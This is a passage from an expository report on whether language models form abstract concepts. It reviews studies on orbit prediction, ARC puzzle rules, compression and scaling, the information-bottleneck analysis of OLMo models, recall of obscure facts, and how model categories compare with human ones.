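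Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned new tasks from a few examples. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the rest, and its inductive bias is the way it does so. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms, shown the force on a planet at a few points, would assume that the force is similar wherever the planet is at a similar distance from the sun. The researchers gave the network small tasks that depended on Newton's quantities and checked whether it filled the gaps in a way that fit those quantities.

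In one version, they made 100 small datasets with 100 examples each. The answers in each dataset were a simple function of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions at new points. If the network grouped orbits by Newton's quantities, each copy should have made similar predictions at points where those quantities were nearly the same. Instead, the copies often made different predictions at such points, and similar predictions at points where the quantities were very different.

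Another version asked for the gravitational force itself. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A very simple method, which knew the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar examples, did well with the same amount of data. So the examples contained enough information for a learner that grouped them in the right way.

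They repeated the exercise on about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. From five samples of the network's predictions, it produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and three of the five did not include the distance at all. When they gave the program predictions from the simple method instead, it found Newton's law every time. The network probably doesn't contain five strange laws of gravity, since the program returns some formula for whatever numbers it gets. But the result does show that the predictions followed no single simple law.

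The design of the simulation explains only part of the network's failure. The simulated planets did not affect each other, so each followed an ellipse, and the network could have predicted the orbits by learning Kepler's geometry without Newton's forces. A planet's mass also had almost no effect on its path, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from it. But for our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces separately for each planet, which removes the planet's mass from the problem and leaves only the direction of the sun and the distance to it. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the results were just as poor.

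The more important objection is that results from a small, specialised model may not apply to large ones. This network was trained only on coordinates, whereas chatbots have far more parameters and were trained on text that includes physics textbooks. The researchers also ran a small trial with three large models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave a model 450 positions and the true force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But all three models can surely state Newton's law, so the trial shows at most that they didn't recognise where it applied, or couldn't carry out hundreds of calculations in writing. Either would be a real limitation, but a different one from never having learned the concept.

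Not all neural networks fail this way. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which examines why the transformer failed, also argues that inductive biases guide what such networks learn about the world. The transformer's failure does show that a model can predict orbits extremely well without learning the underlying law.

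The same researchers ran their test on Othello, the board game from the previous section. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70, almost exactly the same as one without that training. The Othello-trained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 compared with 0.84). It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which makes sense, because its original training did little to reward telling them apart.

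This seems to conflict with the interventions on Othello-GPT, in which editing one square of the represented board changed the predicted moves. The two results are compatible if the network uses the board to choose moves but not to group cases when it learns a new task from a few examples. Other results from Vafa and colleagues support this by showing that training on Othello taught the transformer something about the board that it could reuse. When they trained the networks to judge which player had more discs on the board, the transformer with Othello experience reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one without it.

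### Puzzles and the rules behind the answers

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is the best-known attempt to test abstraction with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on ideas that people pick up early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

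Scores on the original set have risen quickly. The best entry in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the puzzles, and a preview version of o3 then reached 88% on a similar set. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, reported 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its post *Claude Opus 5*. Chollet designed the test to be hard for systems that rely on stored skill, so these scores are hard for sceptics to dismiss, although a correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used to produce it.

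In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In an earlier study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 25% of these puzzles, compared with 91% for people. In the newer study, o3 solved 77% when given the grids as text, slightly more than the 73% that people solved on their first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60%.

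The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. Some captured the idea the puzzle was designed to test, others fitted the examples in an unintended way, and the rest did not fit them. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. The text version uses numbers only as labels for colours, so "second smallest" means nothing in the picture. Yet the rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer.

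When the models could also run Python programs, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Gemini's share was about the same, Claude's was about 19%, and the human share was about 7%. The comparison with people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share would be about the same as o3's, though there is no reason to think they were. People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts with numbers.

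A model might also have made up its stated rule after reaching its answer. The researchers compared the rules with the models' grids, and in over 90% of the cases they examined, the stated rule would produce the grid the model gave. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, but not proof. The models were also somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

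An unintended rule can still be abstract. Claude's rule ignores where the colours are and would work for rows of any length. But it lacks the concept of *middle* and would fail if someone renumbered the colours. Renumbering would therefore show which rule a model uses, just as addition in base 9 shows whether it can carry or has only memorised sums. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments on the original ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, which also suggest that models have adapted too closely to the standard numbering.

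Testing a rule on more cases can also expose a shortcut. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They made 1,600 puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand. Of the reasoning models they tested, all with public weights, Qwen3.5-27B did best on average, getting 63% of the test grids right. But even the most consistent model got all ten test grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

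A model that found the right rule in 63% of puzzles and always applied it correctly would get all ten grids right in 63% of puzzles. If it instead had a separate 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. The actual result lies between the two, so the models were neither guessing afresh on each grid nor applying one correct rule throughout. They may have found rules that work only for some grids, or found the right rule and then made mistakes in long grids of numbers. Scores also varied greatly by concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of grids right for "center" but only 36% for "same and different" and 33% for counting.

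Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of different puzzles. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations even when their rules and layouts were quite different. Puzzles about "inside and outside" grouped together much less well. So the models formed categories that applied across puzzles, but these were mainly based on what to do to an object rather than on the spatial idea the puzzles' designers had in mind.

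Low accuracy can also make models seem to grasp concepts far less well than their stated rules suggest. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the same puzzles as images, it solved only 6%. When it could write programs to analyse the images, it solved 29% but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for instance, and so gave a wrong answer despite having the right idea.

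The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

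The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The foundation's standard harness treats models from all companies alike, and the foundation regards its 62.7% as the figure to use when comparing them. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record of earlier moves and observations that the model can consult. A player who forgets what happened fifty moves ago may fail to finish a game even after working out its rules. The 37-point gap therefore cannot measure missing concepts, because the same model closed it when the harness changed. The 99.9% score also cannot establish whether the model understood the games as people do, because it measures results and not the rules the model inferred.

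## Whether larger and better-performing models are more abstract

Larger language models compress text better than smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression* summarises the evidence that loss falls predictably as model size, training data and computing power grow. In 2022, the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla fitted a formula to this pattern:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

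Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. By this formula, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on the same data lowers the loss by about 0.1, or 0.14 bits per token.

That is nearly 3,000 times what a model saved by identifying the murderer in the earlier example. The saving could come from thousands of similar distinctions, from more names and dates, or from better guesses about commas, and the formula is the same in each case.

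### Compression and benchmark scores

Benchmark scores also rise as compression improves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 public models, all now old. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, with roughly 100 million characters of each. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on, and gave every model the same amount of context. They compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks for knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost along a straight line.

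The correlation between compression and benchmark scores cannot separate abstraction from knowledge. Some of the benchmarks are trivia quizzes, which mostly test facts, and others are mathematics problems, which mostly test reasoning. Huang and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship on most individual benchmarks of both kinds. If one model learned ten million extra facts, another became better at following arguments, and both saved the same number of bits, their average scores could be the same. In practice, training a larger model on more text usually improves both abilities together.

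Scores can also rise without much improvement in either. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment that added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, rose by more than 10 points, but its score on the quiz TriviaQA did not change. A higher score can also come with less abstraction. On the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 solved slightly more than people did, but gave an unintended or incorrect rule for a larger share of its correct answers than people did.

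### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Huang and colleagues left out models too weak for the tested abilities to have emerged, because those models' scores would be mostly noise. The term "emerged" is disputed. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used it for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on some arithmetic tasks until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If such jumps are real, a model might acquire a concept at a certain size, even though loss falls smoothly as models grow.

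Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and four models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the models get the whole answer right 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90% of the time. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but if only perfect answers count, scores stay near zero for the two smaller models and then jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the sharp jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

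Their explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but may not cover every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, even when they used smoother scoring. The average loss can fall smoothly while many separate abilities appear abruptly, because each ability contributes little to the loss.

Sudden or gradual improvement wouldn't settle whether a model has concepts, because a stored answer can appear suddenly and a general rule can form gradually. In a study of grokking by Neel Nanda and colleagues, a network suddenly began solving new modular sums, but the mechanism it used had been developing for some time, so someone who saw only the test scores would have dated the change too late.

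### The Information Bottleneck

Bits per character measure how well a model predicts, but not how it represents what it has read. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measures compression in the models' internal states. It uses the Information Bottleneck, a theory of the best trade-off between discarding information about an input and keeping what predicts a target.

The theory relies on mutual information. I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be the text so far, *Z* the network's internal state and *Y* the text that follows. The best states minimise

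I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

where β sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) the complexity of the states and I(Y;Z) their expressivity. A graph with complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical one is called the information plane. As a summary, they use the ratio

I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

which is the number of bits about what follows for each bit about the input.

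An invented example shows how this could favour abstraction. A language has eight equally common words, four nouns and four verbs. The text after a word reveals whether it was a noun or a verb, but nothing else about it. Half the nouns and half the verbs are long.

| What the internal state keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| Whether it is a noun or a verb | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
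| Whether it is long or short | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The state with the highest ratio groups different words that share a role, whereas the state that keeps the exact word doesn't group anything. Conklin argues more generally in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that a good lossy format places things that serve the same purpose close together, because it has to discard details that don't matter for that purpose. A lossless format, by contrast, can give two similar recordings of a song completely different codes. Lossy compression lets a model deal with a new prompt by placing it near familiar ones.

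This is a good explanation of why compression might produce categories, but the categories depend on the target. A network that predicts the next few words should group inputs that have similar continuations, and those inputs may share a grammatical role or a habit of wording rather than a meaning. The evidence for the theory is also mixed. Its supporters predicted in 2015 that a network would first gain information about its target and then discard irrelevant information about its input, and in 2017 they observed both phases in small networks that classified handwritten digits. Later researchers showed that the second phase can depend on a technical choice in the network's design, and that networks can generalise without it.

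### Three training runs

Conklin and colleagues looked for these phases in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training. They ran the copies on 10,000 samples of web text. To estimate information, they placed 100 random reference points around the space of activations, recorded how close in direction each activation was to each point, and averaged over all the tokens. Activations held a lot of information about a word if they pointed in similar directions for that word but were widely spread across all words.

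The 7-billion-parameter model followed the prediction. In the first phase of training, its states gained information about the text that follows. In the second, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the current token while keeping what helped with prediction, and the ratio rose. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but then its ratio wavered and slowly got worse. Its states also held more information about single tokens and less about their context than the larger models' states did.

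The amount of training data also matters, so these results don't show that abstraction needs more than a billion parameters. Conklin and colleagues examined two Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo 2. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still in the first when its training ended. Perhaps a small model can compress a small dataset well but lacks the capacity for a large one, in which case the size a model needs would depend on what it has to learn.

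### Forty-seven models

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 public models from six families, using average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. Expressivity, the information a model holds about the next token, did not predict the scores on its own (*r* = 0.08). Lower complexity, meaning less information about the current token, weakly predicted higher scores (*r* = −0.38). The ratio of expressivity to complexity was a better predictor (*r* = 0.52). The better models therefore tended to hold less information about the current token for each bit that helped with prediction.

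A correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the models' rankings unexplained. Model size could produce this correlation if larger models have both higher ratios and better scores, so Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that control for the number of parameters. But models of the same size still differ in their training data and release dates, and newer ones tend to score better for many reasons.

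The measure covers very little text, which is the main limit on what it can show about concepts. In the analysis that gave the correlation of 0.52, *X* is a single token and *Y* is the token after it. Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two, three and four tokens and again found that higher ratios went with better scores. They could not use much longer sequences, because those hardly ever recur and the estimates become unreliable. A few of the four-token results exceed the theoretical maximum, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to the shortage of data.

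One of the six benchmarks, MuSR, includes murder mysteries of about 1,000 words. A model's states might encode who had a motive, but a measure based on four tokens cannot detect this, so the information would count as part of the unexplained remainder. The ratio is better evidence of a modest form of abstraction, in which strong models move from a word's identity towards its role in a phrase.

Which information the states keep may matter more for performance than how tightly they are compressed. Conklin and colleagues also measured how much information the states contain about whether people preferred or rejected an answer. This measure correlated with benchmark scores at 0.76, considerably more strongly than the ratio did. On the instruction-following benchmark, the ratio had almost no correlation with scores (*r* = 0.07), while the preference measure had a modest one (*r* = 0.39). Preferred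 answers are often more accurate, so the preference measure may partly reflect whether a model can recognise a correct answer.

### A compression score that does not predict performance

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports no correlation between its compression score and MMLU results. This score has little in common with the one Conklin and colleagues use, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. It is calculated by sorting the vectors for individual words into groups, and it favors simple groupings whose members lie close together, whether or not the groups help to predict anything.

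| Study | What is compressed | What counts as good compression | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Recent text | Few bits per character | About −0.95 (fewer bits, higher scores) |
| Conklin and colleagues | Internal states while a model reads | Little information about the current token for each bit about the next | 0.52 |
| *From Tokens to Thoughts* | Vectors for individual words | Simple, tight groups | None found |

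A model could group all its words for birds tightly and score well in the last row, even if it couldn't use the group to answer a question. A better model might spread the birds out because it encodes differences between them, such as that penguins swim and hawks hunt. *From Tokens to Thoughts* describes its measures as a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning. The three results suggest that better performance goes with more compression when prediction is part of the measure, but not necessarily with tidier categories.

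### Sharing across languages

A more direct test of abstraction is whether larger models represent the same content in the same way when the wording changes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with English paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations. They used a method related to sparse autoencoders to list the features active on each version. For each pair of languages, they then divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs.

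The overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear between languages with different scripts. This is good evidence of abstraction, but a comparison of two models cannot show that size caused the difference. The models may have had different training data, and the researchers had to learn a separate set of features for each.

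Chen and colleagues' study of shared neurons, discussed earlier, compared models of similar size from successive generations, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5. Within each group, the proportion of shared neurons rose with multilingual test scores, with an average correlation of 0.92. In a group of only three models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, but the trend is more convincing when several groups show it.

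Chen and colleagues attribute the trend to model evolution. Because the models in a group were about the same size, extra parameters cannot explain it. Newer models usually have more and better training data, including more text in languages other than English. Their method could not establish that shared neurons reflect abstraction, but if they do, better training can increase abstraction without making the model larger.

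### Concrete and abstract categories

Xiong tested the effect of size within the Llama 3 family, using models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The test covered three physical groups of categories (animals, plants and food) and two abstract ones (events and cognition) from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Xiong used the attribute directions described earlier to predict which categories contain others, for example that every dog is an animal.

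Larger models did slightly better on the physical categories and much better on the abstract ones. Xiong suggests that small models already represent visible attributes, such as shape and movement, and that larger models use their extra capacity for relations that are harder to observe. This fits the earlier argument that a model learns rare distinctions only after common ones, because rare distinctions save few bits.

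Two other explanations are possible. First, the abstract categories had more room to improve. At 8 billion parameters, the scores for recognising attributes were about 82 out of 100 for animals and plants, but only 72 for events and 75 for cognition. Second, GPT-4o supplied the attributes. It is easy to check whether an animal has fur, but the attributes of a mental state are more a matter of opinion, and a larger model might simply give the same answers as GPT-4o more often. Human labels for the abstract categories would help to test the second explanation.

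"Abstract" also has two meanings here. A category of events is abstract because nobody can point to it as they can to a dog. This report uses the word in a second sense, in which even the category *dog* is abstract because it groups different animals. The result therefore suggests that larger models also have categories for harder subjects, not that small models lack categories. The next section covers research in which size made little difference for abstract words.

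### Facts recalled

The effect of size is much clearer for facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote a test of 1,400 questions that range from very easy to extremely obscure. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal. Harder ones ask when a little-known university opened, or what a computer scientist with few citations works on. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

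Facts like these are hard to compress. If a university could have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500) to store. A model might need slightly fewer bits if it has learned that many universities in a country opened after a war, but it can't derive the exact year from general principles.

Across 93 public models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (*R*² = 0.91). The test design makes this relationship look somewhat stronger than it is, because Li sorted questions by difficulty using six reference models of increasing ability and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. However, most of the 93 models were not used to choose the questions.

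Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks but use only some of them for each token, so they have many more parameters in total than are active at any moment. Total parameters predicted factual accuracy better (*R*² = 0.67) than active parameters did (*R*² = 0.41). This is also what one would expect if the test mostly measures storage, since a fact can be stored in a sub-network that is idle most of the time.

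Li also used the test to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reproduced the first version of his work, found that these estimates depended heavily on his choices. Contrary to the paper, his code raised negative scores to zero, which mainly helped small models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They regard the new figure as a sign that the method is fragile, not as the model's true size. Li's revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and gives its estimates as wide ranges.

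### Small models that match older large ones

On many tests, small models have caught up with large ones, which could not happen if all abilities depended on size in the way facts do. Li cites the "densing law", a claim that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. On that account, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on tests such as MMLU. Benjamin and Lawrence distrust the research behind the law, but agree that models of a given size have improved on MMLU and on programming tests, often dramatically.

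Li checked whether the same had happened with obscure facts. He fitted the equation

accuracy = *a* log₁₀ *N* + *b* + *ct*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *t* is the release date in months, and *c* is the monthly improvement at a fixed size. If the densing law applied to facts, *c* would be about 0.0129, or a gain of 46 percentage points over three years. The measured value was 0.0013, or less than 5 points over three years, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence tried many variations on the first version of the analysis, such as comparing only models from the same company, and found almost no improvement over time in any of them.

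So developers have learned to get better test scores from the same number of parameters, but not to store a greater number of obscure facts in them. Li concludes that skills such as reasoning and following instructions can be compressed, and that facts cannot. The claim about facts is well supported, but the one about skills is weaker, because newer models may have trained on material that resembles the tests, or learned from the answers of larger models. Some of the gain on a test like MMLU can also come from practice with its format, as the multiple-choice experiment showed.

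### What parameters buy

A model with more parameters can store more facts. A million unrelated founding years take at least 9 million bits, which would fill 2.5 million parameters at the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. No improvement in training can turn those years into a short rule, so a model needs enough parameters to hold them. A rule for addition, by contrast, takes up the same space whether the model uses it for ten sums or ten billion, so better training might help a small model find it.

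This would explain why facts depend so closely on size and skills do not, but abstractions can depend on facts. A model that has never stored anything about penguins cannot apply its concept of a bird to them. Many useful abstractions, such as a type of legal defence or a class of chemical reactions, belong to narrow fields, and a model may need a lot of detailed knowledge before it can identify what the cases have in common. Li treats the parameters for facts, skills and language as separate shares of the total, but real networks may use the same parameters for several purposes.

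Larger models also usually have more layers, which give them more steps to find an unstated idea and use it before answering. In the earlier experiment that replaced intermediate ideas, such as "spider" with "ant", the swaps worked more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This suggests that the larger model relied on such ideas more consistently, though the two models may differ in ways other than size.

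More capacity can even hinder abstraction, as it did for the largest model trained on the invented language with six word categories. That model made far more passes through its data than large language models usually do, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a bigger network will always learn the more general solution.

Researchers could separate stored facts from abstraction by putting every fact a model needs into the prompt, as Zimmerman and colleagues did when they described their invented languages. On their harder translation task, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did far better than the older Llama 3 with 70 billion. But Qwen3 needed written intermediate steps, and Llama 3 had little training in following instructions, so the comparison shows only that more parameters are not enough. A fairer test would use models of several sizes with the same training data and the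 same number of written steps. If the larger models still did better on rules they had never seen, stored facts would be unlikely to explain the difference.

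## How model categories compare with human concepts

*From Tokens to Thoughts* accepts that language models form categories broadly like ours, but argues that they compress them too tightly. People use a category such as *bird* to guess what an unfamiliar bird will do as well as to recognise one, so they keep more detail than sorting requires. Models learn by minimising prediction error, which favours categories that take fewer bits and lose some of that detail. Human concepts look "inefficient" by a purely statistical measure, but according to the paper, the extra detail makes flexible reasoning possible.

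### Sorting 1,049 words

*From Tokens to Thoughts* compares human categories with the internal vectors of more than 40 language models, most of them with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The human data, digitised for the study, come from three classic experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch from the 1970s and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg from 1978. Participants rated how well an item fits a category, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. Together the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

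The team used two kinds of vectors. A *static embedding* is the list of numbers a model looks up for a word before it does any processing. A *contextual embedding* comes from a later layer, as the model processes the word in a sentence. The team used sentences such as "This is a robin." If a word had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

They then sorted the items with k-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use the human categories. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They set the number of groups to match the number of human categories and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

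Every model did better than chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Google's BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two methods from the early 2010s that give each word a single fixed vector, did about as well as modern models at their best.

BERT is an encoder, which reads the text on both sides of a word, while chatbots are decoders, which read only the text before it. When a decoder reaches "robin" in "This is a robin.", its internal state has to help predict the full stop, and the fact that a robin is a bird is little help. Encoders also did better when the team compared families of models with matching training data. Size made no clear difference in English, but it did after the team translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and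 Russian. The team thinks the small models were trained on too little text in those languages.

The 0.55 score is generous because it comes from whichever layer did best. For static embeddings, the main text gives an average score of 0.45, but an appendix gives much lower scores, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.1 for most of the Llama and Qwen models. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

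The team examined 57 saved copies of OLMo-7B from different points in training to see when the categories form. Agreement with the human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23. The team interprets this second phase as a search for more efficient encodings, and finds a similar early change and slower reorganisation in several other measures. The early rise fits the evidence that models learn groups of words quickly. The later move is harder to interpret, because a category can move to another layer without becoming more compressed.

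### Whether a robin is more of a bird than a penguin

People agree that robins are more typical birds than penguins. To test whether the models reflected such judgments, the team measured the cosine similarity between the vector for each item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category word, such as "bird". They then checked whether the items people found more typical were also more similar to the category word. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the items by typicality and by similarity gave the same order.

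For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. With static embeddings, it was 0.38 for BERT-large and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B on Rosch's 1973 items. The layers that sorted items into categories best generally did worse on typicality than the static embeddings. The team concludes that models learn the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure.

Similarity to a category word is a doubtful measure of typicality, because it reflects everything about how the two words are used. For example, "orange" is also a colour, and "furniture", unlike "chair", has no plural. The template also produces the ungrammatical sentence "This is a furniture." The paper is unclear about what it compared. Its main text describes similarity to the category word, but the captions to its results describe similarity to the centre of a cluster. If higher human scores mean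 *less* typical, as the captions state, agreement should produce negative correlations, but the text treats positive ones as agreement.

Pooling the categories may also have lowered the scores. The thresholds for statistical significance suggest that the team calculated one correlation for all the items in each experiment. A model could rank three birds and three pieces of furniture exactly as people do, but with similarities to "bird" that run from 0.5 to 0.7 and similarities to "furniture" from 0.2 to 0.4. The correlation within each category would be 1, but the pooled correlation would be only 0.48. With ten categories whose ranges didn't overlap, the pooled correlation would be about 0.1. Real ranges overlap, so this is an extreme case, but a low pooled correlation does not show that a model has the order wrong within any category.

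This can't be the whole explanation, because Word2Vec scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on the same test. But everything Word2Vec learned about a word must be in its vectors, while a large language model can do most of its processing in later layers. Llama's tokenizer also splits the items into 2.2 tokens on average, so many of its static word vectors are averages of vectors for word fragments. The results are good evidence that these vectors don't represent typicality in a simple way, but weak evidence about what a model can infer from a whole passage.

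### Starting from a description

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions instead of single words, which provide very little information. After seeing a few worked examples, the models had to supply the word that matched a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers mainly used the base version of Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text. With 24 examples, it produced the exact word for 89% of the objects. The researchers used the model's internal state just before it answered as its representation of the concept.

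The researchers also tried to mislead the model by including the test description in the prompt with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word, so it was not just looking up the description in the prompt. The relations between its representations also stayed nearly the same as the examples changed.

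These representations matched human judgments much better than vectors for single words did. Their correlation with people's similarity ratings on a standard list of word pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, another method that gives each word a fixed vector. The model's representations also predicted how people rated objects on particular features, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. This is closer to graded human knowledge than the typicality results suggest, although speed is not typicality.

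The researchers also assigned each object to the category whose average member it most resembled. This gave the right category for 91% of objects with the language model and 78% with FastText. These scores can't be compared directly with the k-means scores, because the researchers calculated the averages from the human categories. Definitions often name the category, as in "a small bird with a red breast", so part of the model's advantage may come from the definitions, which FastText wasn't given.

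In another test, people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. The model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a limit of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which is unsurprising because it had only read text. The results show that text alone is enough to learn much of the structure of human concepts, at least for everyday objects. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

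### Whose categories are more compressed

The claim that models compress too tightly depends on a score that combines two costs:

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

Here *X* stands for the items and *C* for the groups. I(X;C), the complexity, is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

I(X;C) = log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *n*_c log₂ *n*_c

where *n* is the number of items and *n*_c is the number in group *c*. A few large groups give low complexity. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β, which *From Tokens to Thoughts* sets at 1, determines how much it matters. Lower scores are better.

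Suppose a model places six animals along a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the bat at 3, the penguin at 7, the seal at 8 and the whale at 9. The flying animals are at one end and the sea animals are at the other.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means: robin, sparrow, bat / penguin, seal, whale | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Zoology: robin, sparrow, penguin / bat, seal, whale | 1 | 6.89 | 7.89 |
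| All six together | 0 | 9.67 | 9.67 |
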